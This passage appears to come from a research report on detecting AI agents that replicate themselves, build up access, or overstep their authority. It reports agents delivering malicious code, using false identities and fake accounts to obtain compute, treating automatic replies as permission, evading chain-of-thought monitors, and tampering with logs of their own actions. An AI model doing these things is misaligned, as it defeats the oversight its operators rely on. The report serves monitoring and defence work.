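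Clear instructions greatly reduced violations. On the ten scenarios that had produced the most violations in early testing, Astra delivered malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced this to 4 of 49. The agent is therefore easier to manage than the first result suggests, but a violation rate of 8% is still far too high for an agent with real internet access.

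These results are consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra breaks restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, because AISI looked at one kind of violation in situations chosen to provoke it. OpenAI cautions in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to AISI's statement that it had seen no spontaneous replication.

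The Astra evaluation does not test replication, and the agent in these runs was trying to get the answer to the exercise. But it gathered several things that an agent could also use to replicate. A false identity can be used to open further accounts, and in a separate set of scenarios Astra set up fake accounts to get free computing power. The evidence that an agent will gather some of the means of replication unasked is therefore stronger than the evidence that it will use them to replicate. In November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) extended this kind of test to eight models, including the one behind most of the July incident.

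### Whether anyone would notice

*Self-Sovereign Agent* gives a simple condition for when copying keeps a system alive:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

The number of copies grows only if copies start new copies faster than people shut them down. This means each copy must produce, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. If each attempt succeeds 19% of the time, as it did for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on its first target, a copy must average more than five attempts before it is removed. At a 9% success rate, it must average more than eleven.

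Replication evaluations provide evidence about the first term, but none of those described here measures the second, which depends on how soon anyone notices. AISI's scores cover tasks and do not include detection. Air and colleagues used targets without defences, and nobody was trying to find the copies.

SOCK comes closest to testing monitoring, because it has a second program that watches the agent and logs what it does. The stealth factor *S* falls as the number of logged events and alerts rises. This measures how much evidence an agent leaves, but not whether a monitor could pick that evidence out from the ordinary activity of a busy company. SOCK doesn't measure the watching program's false positive rate, and the program doesn't stop the agent. The published scores also suggest that the stealth factor didn't lower the scores of the top five models. Benchmarks of detectors, such as CSTM-Bench,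 do measure whether a monitor raises an alarm, but they were not built around an agent that copies itself.

In the ten scenarios with the most violations, Astra asked the operator for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Anyone reading those requests would have learned of the plan before Astra carried it out. But the test simulated an agent working alone, so every question got the same automatic reply, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic.

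Automatic replies of this kind are standard in agent evaluations, but evaluators who use them discard a warning that takes no extra work to collect. The warning isn't dependable, because Astra also attacked in many runs without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

Written reasoning could also provide warning, since Astra often discussed the limits of the exercise before going beyond them. However, OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that the model tends to do so without instruction.

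AISI's July incident is more informative about real cases than any of these tests, because staff had to notice activity that was really happening. Dunton reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that AISI has said active monitoring would have revealed the behaviour sooner.

### Replication as a threshold in company policies

AI companies have used replication tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. For Claude 3, the company set the boundary at passing at least half of a set of tasks, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, objected that such a boundary is difficult to translate into a level of risk to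 society.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and prepare safeguards faster, but would not automatically apply them. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that the levels of ability it had first considered did not require the next set of safeguards.

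The current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has no threshold for replication. Two of its four thresholds cover different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research and development. OpenAI has made a similar change. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to move replication from the abilities it tracks to those it researches, so a high score on replication no longer holds back a release.

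There are reasonable arguments for bringing the threshold back. Air and colleagues point out that nobody can contain a self-spreading agent at a single point, because every copy has to be disabled. Responding late is therefore much worse than it would be for an agent on one server. Replication is also relatively easy to test, because evaluators only have to check whether a working copy exists at the end. By contrast, Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research more than once in 2026 and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

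However, a high score on a replication test doesn't mean that a model would replicate without being told to or survive attempts to remove it. A threshold in one company's policy also doesn't restrict models that other companies have already released. For example, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4 on the end-to-end test, and anyone with a suitable machine can run it.

Anthropic's 2024 argument is weaker now, because it concerned fairly low levels of ability and Opus 4.6 has since produced working copies in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse. The argument doesn't settle whether a model that replicates reliably against real defences should trigger stronger safeguards. Setting a threshold at that level would address much of IAPS's objection, because the test would resemble the harm more closely than a set of separate tasks does.

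The nearest threshold in the current policy covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that can act alone and in secret well enough to make serious sabotage plausible. Because access is part of the definition, a model could meet it by gaining access without becoming more skilled. This makes the threshold a closer match for latent capability than a replication score is. But Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first for AI systems used inside AI companies, whereas the concern about replication is mainly about copies on machines that the developer doesn't control.

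Anthropic recommends that developers facing this threshold restrict and monitor what AI systems can do internally, and it promises to describe its own monitoring in a Risk Report every three to six months. An agent's access can change many times between reports. The policy also includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. These logs would record many of the gains in access and resources that agents make, but the plan as described doesn't include a list of what each agent still has.

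## Telling build-up from ordinary work, and deciding when to act

Tokens, background jobs and tunnels are everyday tools for running computers, so an honest agent's records can look much like those of an intrusion. The security company Elastic described a case from July 2026 in which the evidence was consistent with either an honest agent or an intrusion.

### The Elastic case

The alerts came from a developer's Mac. On 20 July, Elastic's software began to flag programs that create tunnels and private network connections. On 21 July it flagged a script that fetched analytics data, and on 22 July it recorded a jump in the number of programs that AI tools were starting. Most of the worrying activity happened on 23 July, in a Claude Code session:

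| What the agent did | Kind of holding | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in to a web application at a temporary public address and fetched a summary of spending | Credential | Connection to a suspicious kind of web address |
| Made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet | Tunnel | Connection to a suspicious web service |
| Installed background jobs to keep the program and its tunnels running after a restart | Persistence mechanism | Persistence by an AI tool |
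| Looked up which related programs were running | None | Listing of running programs |

No single rule covered the whole sequence. Analysts found the Mac on 23 July through two separate searches, one starting from a web domain with a bad reputation and the other from a cluster of behavioural alerts, and then pieced the events together by hand.

Elastic leaves open whether someone used Claude Code to run a private dashboard and check it from elsewhere, or whether the session was something more serious. The dashboard seems more likely, because the agent logged in to what looks like the same application it had just published, and the data was about advertising and spending. Some status messages were in Russian, which could make an analyst more suspicious but shows only what language someone used.

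Elastic's evidence came from the Mac's programs, files and network traffic, which do not record what the user asked for, so more alerts of the same kind would not have settled the matter. Asking the Mac's owner would probably have been the quickest test, but Elastic does not report whether anyone did.

### How often coding agents do such things

Elastic sells detection software and chose this case because it was hard to judge, so the case does not show how common such sessions are. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives broader figures from Windows computers over a week in June 2026, though Sophos also sells detection software. Attempts to reach credentials made up 56.2% of the agent activity that its rules blocked, counted per machine. Many of these attempts came from programs decrypting saved browser data. The example that Sophos traced came from a browser automation add-on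 for Claude Code and was almost certainly harmless. Sophos also blocked an attempt by Cursor, another coding agent, to add a script to the Windows startup folder, and could not establish what the script was for. The percentages cover only blocked activity, so they do not show how many sessions ran without a block.

Academic researchers have measured how often agents overstep, but on tasks designed to tempt them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 500 harmless tasks of this kind. In the 30 tasks about credentials, Claude Code went beyond what the user had authorised in 26.7% of runs, Codex in 16.7%, OpenHands in 10.0% and Gemini CLI in 9.3%. No agent installed an unauthorised persistence mechanism in the 15 tasks that tested for it. This is weak evidence that agents rarely do so, because the researchers attribute results of zero to blind spots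 in their scoring, such as places their software did not monitor.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up benchmark that recorded some form of overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Its software deliberately spent more runs on the scenarios that had caused the most trouble. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first benchmark, but in the second, OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of any combination of agent and model, at 57.2%. Results that change this much with the tasks and the model cannot be taken as the rate in ordinary use.

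*AgentLogs* (2026) may be a better source for counting how often agents create tokens or scheduled jobs during normal work. It is a public dataset of 635,886 sessions in which agents worked on real software projects on GitHub, and GitHub's Copilot agent ran nearly all of them. The count would apply to agents in GitHub's cloud and might be quite different for agents on developers' own computers.

### Ten real cases in 100,000 sessions

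The rate in ordinary work matters because real build-up is probably rare. Suppose that a company runs 100,000 agent sessions and 10 of them contain real build-up. Its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 9 of the 10 real cases, but it also flags 1% of the other 99,990 sessions, which is about 1,000 false alerts. The monitor's precision, or the share of its alerts that are real, is:

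Precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

Here *p* is the share of sessions that contain build-up, 0.0001 in this example. Precision is 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%.

Security teams have had this problem for decades. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it as the base-rate fallacy. It also cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

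The monitor in the example is probably better than a real one would be. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, far more than a company would see. The researchers' own detector, tested with attacks in 2% of sessions, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With 10 attacks in 100,000 sessions, the same formula gives about 2,500 false alerts for every true one, compared with 111 in the example.

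Precision also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. At the same attack rate, the precision of Abbasi and colleagues' detector ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks. CSTM-Bench's monitors also raised far more false alarms on harmless histories that resembled attacks. A company whose agents maintain servers should therefore expect more false alerts than one whose agents edit documents, even with the same monitor.

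*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle. If the company's staff can check about 100 alerts, the false positive rate has to be about 0.1%. A threshold that strict might catch only half of the real cases. Staff could then properly check all 105 alerts, 5 of them true, but the company would miss 5 cases instead of 1.

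### Alerts that require several kinds of holding

Another way to reduce false alerts is to alert only when a session has a credential, a tunnel and a persistence mechanism together. How much this helps depends on how often honest agents have all three at once.

Suppose the company has separate detectors for credentials, tunnels and persistence mechanisms, each with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If the false alarms are independent, all three detectors flag one harmless session in a million. But the false alarms may not be independent, because someone who publishes a dashboard needs a login, a tunnel and a job that keeps the tunnel open. If half of the harmless sessions flagged for a tunnel are also flagged for a credential, and half of those are also flagged for a persistence mechanism, all three detectors flag one harmless session in 400.

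| When the monitor raises an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of holding | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All three, independent in honest work | 7 | 0.1 | 99% |
| All three, often together in honest work | 7 | 250 | 3% |

True alerts fall from 9 to about 7 because each detector misses some cases, and the misses here are independent. The combined rule still removes three quarters of the false alerts when holdings occur together, but staff would need to check about 35 harmless sessions for every real case. The session on the Mac would also have set off this alert.

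Repeated alarms from one detector aren't independent, so a second flag in an episode is weaker evidence than it seems. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector of information leaks with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per tool call. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one, but only 59% did because flags clustered in the same episodes.

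A signal is useful if it is much more common in real build-up than in honest work. The Mac's sessions included settings that skip permission prompts, but these are weak evidence of build-up. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips these prompts. Even if every case of real build-up used such a mode, seeing it would only quadruple the odds of build-up, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 10,000.

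### Whether a holding is legitimate

An investigator can learn more by asking whether the task needed the access or resources, whether someone approved them, whether the agent disclosed them, and whether the agent still has them after the task ends. The answers are less likely to be the same for an honest administrator and an intruder because they concern the reason for having the access or resources.

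| Question | The maintenance agent's nightly job | The tunnel on the Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task need it? | Yes, until Friday | Yes, if the user wanted remote access |
| Did someone approve it? | The engineer approved the task, not the job | Unknown |
| Did the agent disclose it? | Yes, the log gives the reason | Unknown |
| Does it remain after the task? | Yes | Yes, background jobs keep it running |

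It is easiest to judge whether an agent needs the access and resources it holds when the user has written down what the agent may do. Written limits may also restrain the agent. In a paired test by Qu and colleagues, removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the full benchmark, where other features of the tasks also varied, the effect with another model was only 2.6 percentage points and not statistically significant. The result was clearer in a small experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026). In all five runs without a file of rules, the coding agent OpenCode used an access token it had found, but it did so in none of the five runs with such a file. Even if an agent ignores the written limits, a reviewer can check what it holds against them.

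The value of an approval depends on what the person was reviewing. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of the difference may come from people rejecting plans they want improved rather than plans they consider dangerous. Still, a user has probably thought more about a tunnel in an approved plan than about one approved between two other prompts. Agents' own accounts of approval are less reliable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* counted an agent's claim of authorisation only if the claim would hold up when quoted in an audit. Of 64 claims that had provisionally passed, 27 failed this test.

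When an agent discloses access or resources it has acquired, somebody can remove them, but the disclosure is weak evidence of honesty because a deceptive agent may report a scheduled job and describe it as routine. Failure to disclose is also weak evidence of deception, since an honest agent may forget to mention the job. Concealment is more informative, because few legitimate tasks require an agent to tamper with the record of its own actions. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to do this.

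Whether a holding remains after the task is the easiest of these questions to check without trusting the agent, but the investigator has to know when the task ended. Unlike the maintenance task, a dashboard has no clear end, and its owner may want the tunnel to stay open for months. The company could then ask the owner to renew the approval at intervals, and close the tunnel if nobody renews it.

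### Expiry and its cost

Automatic expiry applies the same idea in advance to every holding. A token stops working after an hour, a scheduled job has an end date, and a rented machine switches off at the end of the week. Nobody has to detect leftover access or decide whether the agent meant to keep it.

Many tools that agents use still rely on long-lived credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which often work until someone revokes them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access that supports short-lived tokens. The paper lists credentials that far outlast the task among the main causes of the security incidents it studied.

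Expiry can also interrupt useful work. The maintenance agent created its year-long token because the standard one expired halfway through a long copy. The company could instead renew an hourly token automatically until the engineer closes the task, which would leave at most an hour of surplus access. But if 1% of renewals fail and the agent cannot retry, a six-hour copy with five renewals would stop early about 5% of the time, and a five-day job with 119 renewals about 70% of the time. Long jobs therefore need a way to retry or resume, or staff will start granting exceptions.

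Strict blocking rules can cause a similar problem by making legitimate work look more suspicious, because agents often respond to a block by trying something else. In one of Sophos' examples, Codex tried to download an ordinary Python installer. After several blocks, it switched to another program, which Sophos' rules also blocked. Sophos observes that this kind of switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script.

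Expiry makes detection easier in one respect. If nearly all tokens last an hour, a token valid for a year stands out, and staff have fewer ordinary long-lived tokens to check. The company would also have to restrict the right to issue new tokens.

### Who responds, and when work stops

An alert is useful only if somebody has the job of responding to it and the authority to stop the agent. On the Mac, several rules each detected part of the activity over four days. If different people had handled the alerts, each person might reasonably have closed theirs. Someone who receives all the alerts from the same machine or agent is more likely to see the sequence.

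Responders also need a rule for what to do while the facts are unclear. At OpenAI on 27 June, responders investigated an accurate alert but let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules for chain-of-thought alerts, staff pause the run by default unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Separately, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes but does not guarantee it. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.

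OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. It plans to specify which teams must take part in a response, who may pause work or isolate a system, and who may approve a restart.

The alert on 19 July came an hour and 40 minutes before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. If these time limits had applied and staff had met them, the pause would have come within an hour of the alert. However, the alert came from a security tool, and OpenAI states the 30-minute rules only for its chain-of-thought monitors.

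Responders could also disagree about what counts as a false alert under the rules. The scanning on 27 June was real, but a responder could call the alert false because scanning is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The second would cover the message board that responders had also found.

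A rule that pauses work by default will cause needless stops. In the example of 100,000 sessions, spending ten minutes on each of the 1,009 alerts would take about 168 hours, or roughly four working weeks for one person. If staff cleared only 90% of the false alerts in time, the rule would pause about 100 harmless sessions.

This may still be worthwhile. If a pause would prevent the harm, it pays on average when:

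precision × cost of the harm > (1 − precision) × cost of a needless pause

With 9 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, pausing the agent on every alert is worthwhile only if the harm would cost at least 111 times as much as a needless pause. If a pause costs $100 in lost work, it is justified when real build-up would cause more than about $11,000 of damage. The theft of a company's backups would easily cause that much, but a forgotten test machine might not. The calculation leaves out the effect on staff, who may start to dismiss real alerts after clearing hundreds of false ones. Deadlines make this more likely, because calling an alert false is the easiest way to avoid stopping a colleague's work. A company could have someone else recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

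Smaller interventions do less harm when they are wrong. Anthropic designed auto mode so that after a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once instead of losing the whole session. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent, so ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing people down, but it does not report how many of those blocks were correct.

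An analyst who found the Mac's tunnel could also intervene on a small scale by first disabling the background jobs that would reopen it, then closing the tunnel and asking the owner what it was for. This would disconnect an intruder, but an honest owner would lose remote access to a dashboard only until they replied.
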